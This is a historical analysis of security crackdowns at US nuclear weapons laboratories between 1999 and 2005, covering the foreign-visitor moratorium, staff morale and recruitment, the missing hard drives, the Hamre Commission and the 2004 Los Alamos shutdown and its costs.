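The National Academies held a symposium on 2 and 3 August, and a committee then published a report on openness and the weapons laboratories. The committee argued that spies mainly want detailed designs and manufacturing know-how, while scientists mainly need to discuss basic research, so a laboratory can protect the former and share the latter. Microelectronics companies already did this, publishing research on materials while keeping their chip designs secret.

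The committee was less convincing about the risk. It thought the existing procedures for foreign visitors had been generally adequate because they had apparently led to no significant recent losses, but laboratories that rarely checked their visitors would have had difficulty noticing a spy. The members had not seen the classified assessments as a group, and they acknowledged that most of their report was about the benefits of openness. They had better support for their warning against prejudice. The only foreign national they knew of who had worked at a weapons laboratory and been involved in espionage was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who spied for the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

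Wolfgang Panofsky, who had written the Stanford critique's chapter on nuclear weapons, was worried about science beyond the weapons laboratories. In *National security and scientific communication* (2000), he asked whether the espionage allegations had created a new environment for science. He pointed out that the Cox and Rudman reports and the intelligence review had alleged failings in the defence establishment, but none had made such claims about foreigners at academic research institutes.

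Others thought the debate overlooked what Americans learned from exchanges. An American who had twice visited China's nuclear weapons academy wrote for the Arms Control Association that his hosts had always been at least as forthcoming as Americans were with Chinese visitors. He described a tension between "security by restriction", which relies on keeping knowledge from others, and "security by achievement", which relies on staying ahead of them.

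Lane also argued that limits on current basic research were poorly suited to what the controls were now meant to protect. During the Cold War, the United States had tried to delay rivals' use of the latest technology. By 2000 it was mainly trying to stop other countries from acquiring weapons technology that it had itself mastered by 1945 or 1960. He noted that even the Reagan administration had said in a 1985 directive that basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that any part needing secrecy should be classified. However, this was a stronger argument against restricting university research than against keeping visitors away from a site that held warhead designs.

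The Rudman panel, DOE's harshest official critic, wanted to keep the visitor programme but control it better so that spies could not exploit it. In report passages published by the American Institute of Physics, the panel wrote that some foreign scientists had made contributions "so unique that they are all but irreplaceable".

### Who the foreign scientists were

Two groups of scientists and managers examined the foreign presence at the laboratories in the spring of 1999. Both published their findings in June, before the moratorium became law, so the findings can show what Congress put at risk but not the moratorium's effects.

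The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board formed a working group in March, at Richardson's request. John McTague, a retired Ford vice president, chaired it. The members visited Livermore but not Los Alamos or Sandia, and relied partly on examples the laboratories had chosen. They credited scientists from sensitive countries with important work in genetics, nuclear and particle physics, materials, combustion, climate modelling and astrophysics.

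Most of the foreign scientists named as examples worked at sites that the moratorium did not cover. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Emil Trakhtenberg, from Russia, had designed vacuum chambers for an X-ray source, and similar facilities around the world were adopting his design. Wenbing Yun, from China, had built an X-ray microscope there with the best resolution yet achieved for high-energy X-rays. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, several Chinese scientists had belonged to a team that won a supercomputing prize. The main example from a weapons laboratory was Natalia Zaitseva's work on growing crystals at Livermore.

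The working group recommended background checks on every long-term assignee from a sensitive country, even at laboratories with no secret work, because assignees spent far more time with staff and equipment than short-term visitors did. But it wanted each location's security to depend on the risk there, rather than on whether secret work existed elsewhere on the site.

*Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) presented the findings of the laboratory's Fellows, a group of 72 senior scientists and engineers. On 4 June they counted 459 foreign nationals in technical jobs at Los Alamos, as permanent or temporary staff, postdoctoral researchers or students. That was equivalent to about 6% of the full-time workforce.

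The laboratory depended much more on foreigners when it recruited young scientists. Between December 1997 and February 1999, 340 people applied for postdoctoral posts. Foreign nationals made up 53% of them, and 41% of those came from sensitive countries. A ban on hiring from those countries would have removed about 22% of applicants. When Los Alamos advertised a post in nuclear materials, 24 people applied, and none was a US citizen.

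The Fellows also listed 22 examples of valuable work by scientists from abroad. An Indian scientist led a Defense Department project on detecting or countering biological weapons. A Chinese scientist had helped develop a method for making superconducting wire, and another had won the Fellows' research prize for work on turbulence. A German scientist helped lead research on storing radioactive waste. A Russian had contributed to unclassified shock-wave experiments related to the weapons programme's computer simulations.

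These examples show that foreign nationals did important research, some of it with military uses, but they leave open whether Los Alamos could have found Americans to do it. The Fellows had also chosen the cases to support their argument. The nuclear materials search is better evidence that some posts were hard to fill with citizens, though it was only one search.

The Fellows acknowledged that foreign colleagues might learn secrets in conversation. They thought a leak would most likely require a serious violation by a cleared American, and that training and vigilance could control this risk.

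### Losses at Los Alamos

By June 1999 the Fellows were already reporting that people were leaving and turning down offers. In February, Los Alamos had chosen five foreign nationals as the top candidates for a prestigious fellowship funded by the laboratory director. Three of them, from Russia, China and India, turned it down. The top two told their sponsors they did so because of the situation at the laboratory.

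These refusals are the closest thing to a measured effect in the public record, but they are hard to interpret. The Fellows did not say how many candidates normally refused, and they noted that universities and companies often hired the best applicants first. The refusals came months before Congress enacted the moratorium, so the moratorium itself could not have caused them. The candidates were probably reacting to the spy scandal, the first restrictions at the laboratory and the prospect of tighter ones.

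Wilhelmy said those early restrictions included locking some foreign nationals out of their offices and temporarily denying foreign postdoctoral researchers the smart cards they needed for computer access. The laboratory had also refused to renew some appointments under newly applied criteria and prevented some foreign staff from applying for jobs for which they were qualified. One Russian researcher wanted to stay but could not because of limits on using laboratory funds for foreign nationals, so he went to the University of New Mexico.

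Foreign staff were also unsure which subjects they could work on. DOE was asking laboratories to list "sensitive" technologies, a category the Fellows considered vague enough to cover almost everything. They said some foreign colleagues thought it safer to do nothing than to work on a subject that might turn out to be sensitive. If DOE treated all plutonium research as sensitive, Los Alamos could lose the international exchanges that had made its findings on nuclear waste storage more credible. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board also opposed the lists, arguing that DOE should classify truly dangerous projects and rely on existing export rules for the rest.

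Physicist Joe Thompson did unclassified research at Los Alamos. In The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* (December 1999), he said that one of his foreign scientists had left because he no longer felt comfortable there. Thompson had also withdrawn an offer to a leading postdoctoral candidate he had been recruiting for almost a year, and a joint project with Russian scientists had been postponed indefinitely.

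These losses were real, but the newspaper did not say which rule caused each one. The moratorium exempted existing foreign staff who had undergone a review, so it does not explain why someone would feel uncomfortable enough to leave. It could explain the withdrawn offer, since a new recruit from a sensitive country would have needed a waiver.

Two of the reported cases probably involve the same person. The Fellows described a Chinese spectroscopy specialist who had turned down a permanent post and chosen the University of Pennsylvania. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Feng Gai had left Los Alamos for the same university, partly because of the spy case.

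One second-hand report suggests that the effects may have spread beyond the weapons laboratories. Irving Lerch, who handled international affairs for the American Physical Society, passed on a complaint from a colleague at another DOE laboratory that invited visitors were being treated like "criminals".

### Work with Russia

The laboratories' work in Russia was the part of their foreign collaboration most directly related to American security. Russia had about 650 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside weapons, at about 40 locations, and the laboratories were helping to secure it. In the Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation*, Kenneth Luongo, a former head of DOE's arms control office, expected the two countries to have secured close to 100 tonnes by 2000. The work had required hundreds of visits between laboratories,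 and he thought it would need many hundreds more.

Luongo reported three disruptions in the first few weeks after the Cox committee published its report:

- A laboratory withdrew an invitation to a senior Russian scientist who had no ties to foreign intelligence, because of the stricter checks.
- A national laboratory's Washington office turned away a Russian military officer.
- Organisers postponed a major meeting of American and Russian laboratory specialists because of delays in background checks.

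Luongo was well placed to hear about such problems, but he also ran an organisation that promoted this cooperation. All three incidents took place before the moratorium, and background checks caused at least two of them. The later exemption for nuclear security work therefore removed a threat Luongo feared, but not the cause of the delays he had seen.

The delays were predictable, because checking every visitor from a sensitive country would mean about eight times as many background checks. The three laboratories obtained only about 300 checks a year in 1994–96, but by 1998 they were receiving roughly 2,500 such visitors a year. DOE aimed to finish each check in ten days, but the National Academies committee learned that checks were taking far longer in 1999. Congress said in the new law that checks should take no more than 15 days, but did not make this limit binding.

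After the ban ended, the Arms Control Association reported that the ban had disrupted normal contact between American and foreign scientists and harmed joint work between laboratories, but gave no examples or figures.

### The missing count

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of visitor numbers before, during and after the moratorium, which would show how much it reduced visits. The figures from before the ban are also inconsistent. GAO's *DOE Security* (1996) gives an average of nearly 6,000 foreign visitors a year from January 1993 to June 1996, and other official figures give a total of 7,600 for 1998. The National Academies committee reported 6,398 for 1998, but its numbers match GAO's yearly averages for 1994–96, so it probably misdated older data.

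The number of visits from sensitive countries almost certainly fell, because the law kept those visitors out by default and there were few waivers. But the exemptions for existing staff and for work with former Soviet states covered an unknown share of the roughly 2,500 people a year, and some of the others may have met their American colleagues at universities or conferences instead. No one published a count of the joint projects the laboratories cancelled or delayed, or of the papers their scientists wrote with colleagues from sensitive countries before and after the ban.

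## Morale, recruitment and departures at the laboratories, 1999–2001

Laboratory managers also feared losing their American staff, including the small group who design warheads. By late 2000 a senator, many of the scientists and a review ordered by the Secretary of Energy said the laboratories were already losing staff. Departure figures from before the crackdown help to test this claim.

### Staffing before the crackdown

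Two years before the spy scandal, Congress set up a commission to study the weapons workforce. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles commission after its chairman, retired admiral H. G. Chiles, reported on 1 March 1999, a week before Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee. It held about 75 focus groups with more than 1,000 people at the laboratories, the factories that make warhead parts and the Nevada Test Site. It also sent out about 10,700 surveys and got 5,733 back.

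Few people were leaving the laboratories by choice:

| Laboratory | Staff who left in 1998, excluding retirements and layoffs | Same, staff under 35 | All departures, yearly average 1993–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 2.1% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Livermore | 2.0% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Sandia | 2.9% | 8.0% | 5.9% |

Three-quarters of survey respondents would recommend their workplace, and laboratory staff were more positive than the rest. But only 44% of those under 30 intended to do weapons work until they retired, compared with 71% of all respondents. Scientists with doctorates cared much more than their colleagues about being able to publish.

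The commission also described several problems that people later blamed on the crackdown. More than 60% of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, and a new designer needed to work alongside an experienced one for at least five years. Average salary offers to new computer-science graduates had risen 12% in 1998. Slow security clearances left recruits doing unclassified work for long periods, often unrelated to the jobs they had been hired for. Staff resented DOE's micromanagement, with reactions ranging from anger to "resigned despair". The commission concluded that the weapons programme was "not in crisis" but needed help soon.

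### The missing hard drives

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire burned near Los Alamos, staff noticed that two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, were missing from a vault in X Division, the weapons design group where Lee had worked. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which would help find and disable a terrorist's nuclear device. Team members carried the drives to use in their laptops.

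The Los Angeles Times' *Other Nations' Arms Data on Drives* (2000) reported that the drives held diagrams and assessments of French, Chinese and Russian warheads as well as American weapons secrets. They would work in almost any laptop without a password. Scores of people could enter the vault without signing in or out, so no record showed when the drives had left. One congressman criticized the record-keeping as worse than his hometown library's, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported.

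The laboratory's rules gave staff eight hours to report such a loss, but senior managers did not hear of it until 1 June. Some employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until 30 May, when staff established that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Managers rejected this argument. On 16 June an employee found both drives behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside X Division's security perimeter.

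The FBI reportedly had nearly 60 agents at Los Alamos when the missing drives turned up, and treated the area as a crime scene. Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) describes plans to give lie-detector tests to the 28 people who could enter the vault alone and the 57 who could enter with an escort. Prosecutors questioned weapons scientists before a grand jury, and some of the scientists took out second mortgages to pay their lawyers.

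The loss was particularly embarrassing because DOE had announced new controls on removable disks and drives a year earlier. The laboratory's director, John Browne, told a House subcommittee in July that his first reaction had been "how could this happen at Los Alamos after all the events of last year?" (Browne 2000, *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne*). House members proposed a resolution demanding that those responsible for security be held accountable for the failure (Congressional Record 2000).

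The FBI concluded that nobody had tampered with the drives, according to *Secret costs*, an article in the online magazine Salon (Morgan, 2000). That did not settle whether anyone had read or copied them. In September the outside reviewers Richardson had appointed still could not say why the drives had gone missing, or whether they had been behind the photocopier all along.

### The Baker–Hamilton review

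On 13 June Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former Republican leader of the Senate, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, to find out how the loss had happened and what should change. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton 2000), published on 25 September, drew on interviews with dozens of people inside and outside DOE, a questionnaire, and visits to Los Alamos and Sandia. On 8 August the two men held two discussions with members of X Division and NEST, promising not to identify the speakers. The two men avoided anyone the FBI thought might have been involved.

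Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, who reviewed the hard-drive incident in 2000, found that the Wen Ho Lee case, the Cerro Grande fire and the hard-drive investigation had together "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos. Staff described crime-scene tape in their offices and colleagues locked out of theirs. One summed up the new rules as "zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ". Another said he would once have tried to work with the security staff but was now scared and would talk to nobody.

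Baker and Hamilton thought this endangered security as well as science. If an honest mistake could lead to prosecution, people would hide mistakes, and inspectors would learn less about weaknesses. *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Jim Danneskiold, a Los Alamos spokesman, agreed that staff would think twice about reporting violations. The newspaper exaggerated in reporting that Baker and Hamilton considered the crackdown a greater danger than the loss of nuclear secrets. They called the damage to morale the most worrying of the *known* consequences, and said that losing the data on the drives would be extremely harmful.

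They also severely criticized security at the laboratory. Taking the drives out of the vault without accounting for them had broken existing rules, and so had the delay in reporting. Nobody seemed sure who was in charge. Some DOE officials thought Los Alamos managers were responsible for NEST's security, while the managers thought DOE was. The University of California's contract made the university responsible, but the former chairman of its own advisory committee on the laboratories did not know this. They thought Richardson's "security czar" had made things worse because he was responsible for security but had no authority over the people doing the work.

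Their main recommendations were to:

- make the head of NNSA responsible for security, with a single chain of command down to each employee;
- encrypt and bar-code disks, and record who entered and left vaults;
- protect large collections of secrets more strictly than the individual documents in them;
- consult staff before changing the rules;
- end the "zero tolerance" policy, so that people could report lapses without fear of undue punishment.

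Los Alamos was not against tighter security. Danneskiold told Morgan that the laboratory would probably prefer to return to strict accountability, under which staff had signed every secret document in and out. The government had relaxed that system in the early 1990s. The scientists objected to the threat of punishment and to rules that kept changing and sometimes made no sense. Hugh Gusterson, an MIT anthropologist who studied weapons scientists, said that they now had to shut down their computers and lock their safes every time they went to the bathroom. Baker and Hamilton heard much the same complaint from people who could not finish running programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

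The review is good evidence of fear and anger among the weapons designers, but weaker evidence about the laboratory as a whole, because the staff discussions involved the two groups most exposed to the FBI investigation. The reviewers based their finding on productivity on what people told them, and gave no measure of work delayed or left undone. They also gave no figures to support their statement that the laboratories' ability to attract and keep talented people had "already been eroded".

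### Resignations

The best figure on departures shows no general exodus. In Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000), a December interview, Browne, the director of Los Alamos, said that the laboratory's overall attrition had not changed appreciably in five years. He acknowledged losses in key fields such as computer science, but said that private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel money had mattered as much as security. A director has reasons to play down departures, but in August Browne had told members of Congress that morale had suffered because staff felt their loyalty was in question, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, an organisation that monitors the laboratory.

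A laboratory could suffer serious losses with little change in its overall turnover rate. Los Alamos had about 6,900 employees in 1998, so 2.1% turnover meant about 144 departures. Losing 20 more weapons designers in a year would have raised the rate only to 2.4%, but the laboratory would have had great difficulty replacing them.

One employee told Baker and Hamilton that Los Alamos had lost half its computing-science staff in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. Danneskiold also described "a real exodus" from the main computer-science group, but he attributed it to better-paid jobs. The three years began well before Lee's dismissal, so punishment can explain only part of the loss.

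Douglass Post, who led a group of about 100 weapons scientists at Livermore, gave the most detailed account from that laboratory. He told Daukantas in January 2000 that he had recently lost five people, including one who had waited 13 months for a clearance before leaving for Netscape, the internet software company. Post blamed low morale, nearby Silicon Valley employers, delays in getting clearances and computer accounts, and the recent stand-downs. He said higher turnover would put more people with knowledge of secrets into private companies. He thought someone trying to cripple American security could hardly have done more damage.

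Five departures from a group of 100 would be well above Livermore's 2% turnover in 1998, but Post did not say over what period they occurred, and turnover in a group that small can be high by chance. DOE's cut in funding for clearances, which was separate from the new controls, contributed to the longest delay he described. David Cooper, who ran Livermore's computing directorate, disagreed with Post about the effects of the controls. He said that the complaints he had heard were about a lack of trust, and that people who came to work at Livermore understood the restrictions.

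Other Livermore managers did think departures were rising. David Pehrson, a deputy associate director for engineering, warned of "a slow, creeping kind of thing" that would weaken the laboratory's ability to do its work (HPCwire, 2000). The article, about scientists leaving for technology companies, put normal attrition at the weapons laboratories at about 4% a year and described four Los Alamos employees leaving together to join a former colleague.

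### Applications and refused offers

Retired Los Alamos scientists predicted trouble with recruiting as soon as the FBI arrested Lee (Mahesh 1999, in *Ex-Workers*). In September 2000 Danneskiold, the laboratory's spokesman, reported that the number and quality of applicants had not fallen, but that more of the people chosen were turning the laboratory down. He gave no figures, but a spokesman had little reason to invent the problem.

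In the column *Why science can't be done in isolation*, a Los Alamos scientist wrote that, "by my count", 60% fewer top researchers were accepting postdoctoral fellowships. He did not say how many people he had counted. The Los Alamos Fellows had reported in June 1999 that three of five leading foreign candidates (also 60%) turned down a prestigious fellowship, so the column may be describing a very small group.

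According to the Fellows, foreign nationals made up 53% of the 340 people who applied for postdoctoral posts at Los Alamos between December 1997 and February 1999. In December 1999, only three of the 56 applicants were foreign nationals, or about 5%, though the laboratory may not have counted applicants in the same way both times.

A hiring moratorium explains much of this fall. Los Alamos had stopped hiring foreign nationals in November unless Richardson granted a waiver, so few had any reason to apply. Allen Hartford, who directed science and technology programmes there, told Daukantas that the moratorium had made little difference to postdoctoral recruitment because so few applicants were foreign, but the moratorium itself may have kept them from applying. Applications from US citizens seem to have held up. There were 53 in December 1999, compared with an average of roughly 32 a quarter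 in the earlier figures, although a single hiring round is limited evidence.

Sandia hired fewer than 100 people in 2000, down from more than 400 in 1999. It attributed the drop to its budget, so the drop is weak evidence of whether people wanted to work there.

### Asian American scientists

The Lee case affected Asian American staff differently from their colleagues. In June 1999 Richardson began meeting them at the weapons laboratories and appointed a task force on discrimination. He said he wanted to fight the "murmurs, whispers and jokes" about their loyalty (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Huan Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for more than 20 years, told The Christian Science Monitor that his Chinese American colleagues all felt "saddened and depressed". One had taken early retirement and moved to unclassified work.

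In June 2000, while Lee was still in solitary confinement, two scholarly organisations called on Asian American scientists to boycott jobs at federal laboratories, according to Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian*. Supporters of a boycott said the laboratories harassed scientists of Asian descent and refused them promotion. DOE officials denied these allegations.

Danneskiold said that by September the number of Asians and Asian Americans accepting the best posts at Los Alamos had "virtually dried up". The New York Times had also reported that fewer were applying. The decline mattered a great deal for recruitment because Asians and Asian Americans earned more than a quarter of the science and technology doctorates at leading American universities. But Danneskiold grouped US citizens with foreign nationals, whom the laboratory could not hire without a waiver, so his statement does not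 show how many Asian Americans chose to stay away.

The boycott probably contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since leading candidates from China and India had turned down Los Alamos in early 1999. Many people had also seen how the government treated Lee. Gusterson said the image of Lee in shackles as he met his family haunted scientists at the laboratory, whatever their background.

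In 2000 DOE's task force on racial profiling collected many reports of bias against Asian and Asian American scientists after the charges against Lee. In April 2001 the department's inspector general found that scientists of Asian descent had not faced racial profiling when they applied for security clearances. Glanz (2001) wrote in *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* that this appeared to contradict much of the earlier study. Both findings could be right, because a laboratory can process clearances fairly while managers and colleagues treat people with suspicion. Even if fears of bias were exaggerated, they could deter scientists who had offers from several universities.

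### How much each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | Main examples | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Browne's statement on attrition, and the 56 applications that Daukantas reported | No general exodus from Los Alamos by late 2000, and very few foreign applicants in one hiring round |
| Survey | Chiles commission | Attitudes before the crackdown only |
| Interviews | Baker and Hamilton | Widespread fear and anger in X Division and NEST |
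| Managers' accounts | Danneskiold on refused offers, Post on resignations | Recruiting became harder and some people left, but not how many |
| Second-hand reports | Gusterson, in Morgan, on designers looking for other jobs or considering early retirement | Some designers were talking about leaving |

Browne made a claim about the yearly rates but did not publish them or say whether they included retirements.

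### Pay, budgets, fire and age

The crackdown coincided with the height of the technology boom, when companies could offer signing bonuses and stock options that laboratories under government contract could not match. Pay is probably the main reason computer scientists left, and the Chiles commission had warned about competition for them before the scandal. But pay does not explain why Asian and Asian American candidates in particular stopped accepting the best posts, since companies were competing for everyone with the same skills. That difference between groups is the best evidence that the Lee case and the restrictions had a separate effect.

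Money for research was also short. A spokesperson for the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser project, said that the budget, not security fears, had influenced recent resignations (*Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* (2000)). In September 2000, Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico told the Senate that morale at the three weapons laboratories was at "an all-time low", and blamed security problems, cuts to research funds and "punitive restrictions" on travel (*Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000)). The bill he was supporting would give the laboratories more money, so he had a reason to emphasise their troubles.

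The effects of the budget cuts and the spy scandal on departures are hard to separate, because some of the cuts may have come from anger in Congress over the scandal. In June 1999 the House voted to take money from contractors' travel funds to pay for counterintelligence. A physicist who left because he could no longer attend conferences might have blamed either the budget or the crackdown.

The fire certainly added to the strain at Los Alamos, and Baker and Hamilton included it among the causes of low morale. But it cannot explain the refused fellowships that the Fellows reported in June 1999, or Post's complaints in January 2000 about Livermore, which is in California. Both came before the fire.

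So many designers were close to retirement, with few successors, that every departure was more damaging. Their age would have led to steady retirements even without a scandal. Frightened staff may also have retired earlier than planned, as Gusterson had heard, but a large wave of early retirements at Los Alamos would be hard to reconcile with Browne's account, unless he left retirements out.

Some of the low morale was unrelated to the spy scandal. In February 2001 the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) warned the Senate of "deep morale and personnel problems", missed deadlines and a deteriorating system for producing weapons.

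The crackdown very probably damaged morale among weapons designers and made Los Alamos less attractive to Asian and Asian American scientists. It probably also led some people to leave for better-paid jobs sooner than they otherwise would have. It is impossible to tell from the public figures how many did, because nobody kept comparable records of why people left each laboratory before and after March 1999.

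The weapons workforce did not collapse in the years that followed. In 2005 GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* found that contractors were managing most of their recruitment problems, though clearances were still slow and the pool of technically trained candidates was shrinking. GAO put the number of critically skilled workers at about 10,200 in fiscal year 2003, 37% of them older than 51. The Chiles commission, using a different definition, had counted about 9,100 weapons specialists in 1998. These counts do not measure whether the replacements were as good as the designers who left.

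## The Hamre Commission, the 2004 Los Alamos shutdown and later reviews, 2002–2015

In October 2000, a few weeks after Baker and Hamilton reported on the damage to morale at Los Alamos, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered a much broader study. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, led the Commission on Science and Security, which considered how all of DOE's laboratories, including those that did no secret work, could protect secrets and still do first-rate research.

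### The Hamre Commission

The commission had 19 members. According to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002), they included William Webster, a former CIA director; James Schlesinger, who had run the CIA, the Defense Department and DOE; and Burton Richter, a former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Spencer Abraham, who succeeded Richardson in 2001, kept the commission going and asked its members to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science. He released their report on 20 June 2002.

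The members met no scientist who thought secrets unimportant, and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about which information needed protection, how much it needed and how to provide it. The commission concluded that DOE's policies put both security and science at risk, and identified five problems:

- DOE's layers of headquarters, field offices, contractors and laboratories made it hard to hold anyone accountable.
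- Cooperation between scientists and security staff had broken down.
- DOE had no department-wide method of comparing risks, so it could not set priorities or weigh a security measure against its cost to research.
- Security budgets had grown, but almost none of the money went towards replacing a slow, paper-based system.
- Computer security received too little attention.

In *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002), Hamre wrote that security staff believed scientists did not appreciate the threats and needed detailed rules, while scientists believed security staff cared more about demonstrating compliance than about protecting secrets. He thought the measures of 1999 and 2000 had made this distrust worse, partly because DOE had also applied them to laboratories with few or no secrets.

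The commission's first remedy was to make line managers, the people directly in charge of the work, responsible for its security. A laboratory director would be both chief scientist and chief security officer, control the budgets for science and security, and answer for failures in either. Security specialists would advise the director, and DOE headquarters would set standards and check results without prescribing methods. Richardson had done the opposite in 1999, when he gave responsibility for security to a central office under a "czar".

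The second remedy was to match protection to risk. Hamre compared the sensitive work to a few islands in an ocean of unclassified science, and argued that trying to guard the whole ocean would leave the islands poorly protected. Before adding a rule, managers would ask how much protection it added and what else the same money or working time could achieve.

The commission also wanted scientists to help make security decisions. It proposed a council of laboratory, security and counterintelligence staff under the deputy secretary, similar groups at each site, and temporary staff exchanges between the laboratories and headquarters.

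The commission recommended that DOE leave room for judgement in its "zero tolerance" policy, use polygraphs mainly in investigations, and give laboratory directors some discretion over advance checks on foreign visitors doing unclassified work. It also recommended that DOE stop using the label "sensitive unclassified information", which had no usable definition and had led laboratories to invent their own labels.

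US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Hamre wrote that laboratory staff were limiting their work with foreign colleagues for fear of breaking the rules, because nobody had clearly defined which technologies were sensitive. He did not say how many projects this affected.

DOE said it had "begun to implement" 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, a much weaker claim than having adopted them. Its list of accomplishments included a trial of biometric identification and a working group on sharing intelligence about terrorism, according to Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report*. Abraham said the report validated much of what he was already doing. Anne Witkowsky, the commission's director, wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*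 that it was too early to measure any results.

On polygraphs, at least, change was slow, and DOE did not adopt narrower rules until 2006.

### How Los Alamos came to a halt

Los Alamos had more trouble in 2002, this time over accounting as well as security. Bush administration officials pressed its director, John Browne, to resign, according to *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (Dawson, 2005). Pete Nanos, a retired admiral, replaced him in January 2003.

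Removable disks and drives were still a problem. After staff reported some missing in late 2003, the laboratory moved data onto secure networks and cut its stock of classified media from more than 80,000 items to about 35,000. In July 2004 two more disks appeared to be missing. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July 2004 | Staff report two classified disks missing |
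| 9 July | Los Alamos stops many operations with nuclear materials at one site because of a safety violation |
| 14 July | A laser partially blinds an undergraduate who is not wearing the required eye protection |
| 15 July | Nanos halts all work with classified disks and drives |
| 16 July | Nanos extends the stand-down to the whole laboratory, except for critical work |
| 23 July | DOE orders other sites to stop using the most sensitive disks and drives until they have counted them |
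| 18 August | The last low-risk activities at Los Alamos have permission to resume |
| 16 December | All moderate-risk activities and 47% of high-risk ones have permission to resume |
| 27 May 2005 | The stand-down officially ends |

Los Alamos and NNSA sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and rated 341 as low risk, 25 as moderate and 18 as high. Low-risk activities included office work and unclassified computing, while high-risk ones included work with nuclear materials and with classified disks. Before low-risk work could resume, supervisors met each employee individually and checked that they had completed required reading and training. Higher-risk work needed a self-assessment, a review by senior managers, and approval from both Nanos and NNSA's site manager.

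The reviews identified 430 problems that staff had to correct before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. Los Alamos also destroyed about 15,000 more disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 storage vaults run by security specialists.

Investigators then found that the two missing disks had never existed, although someone had entered inventory numbers for them. Employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. Two of them had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, and officials said an honest count might have solved the mystery quickly.

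Although no secret had been lost, the error was serious because Los Alamos could not establish whether two classified disks reported missing had ever existed, and its staff had lied about checking. Reports that the disks had never existed appeared later that summer, but in the autumn laboratory officials would neither confirm nor deny them, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). By then Los Alamos had fired four people and punished eight others over the disks and the laser injury.

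The shutdown was a response to the laser accident as well as the missing disks. NNSA officials said, in a statement quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group (LASG), that inattention to safety had worried them more than the disks. Nanos had stopped only work with classified media before he decided to close the whole laboratory, so the disks alone might have led to a much narrower halt. Much of the later delay came from safety reviews of hazardous experiments.

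### What the shutdown cost

Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million. NNSA put it at no more than $370 million.

| Cost | Los Alamos estimate | NNSA upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on research programmes | $74 million | $196 million |
| Support services | $23 million | $154 million |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

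GAO judged neither figure accurate because Los Alamos had not recorded how much time its employees spent on the stand-down. The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat partly reopened units. GAO gave the example of a unit with daily labour costs of $10,000, where high-risk activities take up 10% of staff time. Once all but the high-risk work had resumed, Los Alamos would count $1,000 a day, while NNSA would still count the full $10,000.

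The Los Alamos figure was too low because it left out support services for work that was still suspended. Including them would have raised the total to about $155 million. NNSA acknowledged that its own figure of $370 million was too high. NNSA meant it as a ceiling, but some later accounts give it as the actual cost, including the publisher's summary *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011).

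Neither estimate included the cost of fixing the 3,047 less urgent problems or of later delays to research. Other DOE sites reported spending $13.2 million on their own halts, more than a third of it at Livermore.

Most of the money went to salaries that the government would have paid anyway, so a laboratory spokesman told Physics Today that the focus on safety and security had cost nothing beyond normal operating costs. The stand-down did not add to the budget, but taxpayers were paying for research that staff could not do. NNSA proposed making the University of California pay $14.3 million of the cost, and they were still negotiating in late 2005. Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported the stand-down but objected to taxpayers paying for it, according to the committee's news release *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses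 Say*.

### Delays and recovery

Weapons research suffered most because it used the most hazardous facilities and had the strictest deadlines. The final design review for refurbishing the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, was three months late. Repairs fell six months behind on an X-ray machine that photographs mock warheads as they implode. Los Alamos officials reported delays to 10 of the 28 second-level experimental milestones scheduled for the fiscal year ending in September 2004.

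Programme managers told GAO that almost all the affected programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. They met their original deadlines by sending staff to other laboratories, obtaining exemptions for urgent tests, dropping less important tests and allowing less time to analyse results. This left designers little time to respond if the remaining tests produced a surprise, though none had by late 2005.

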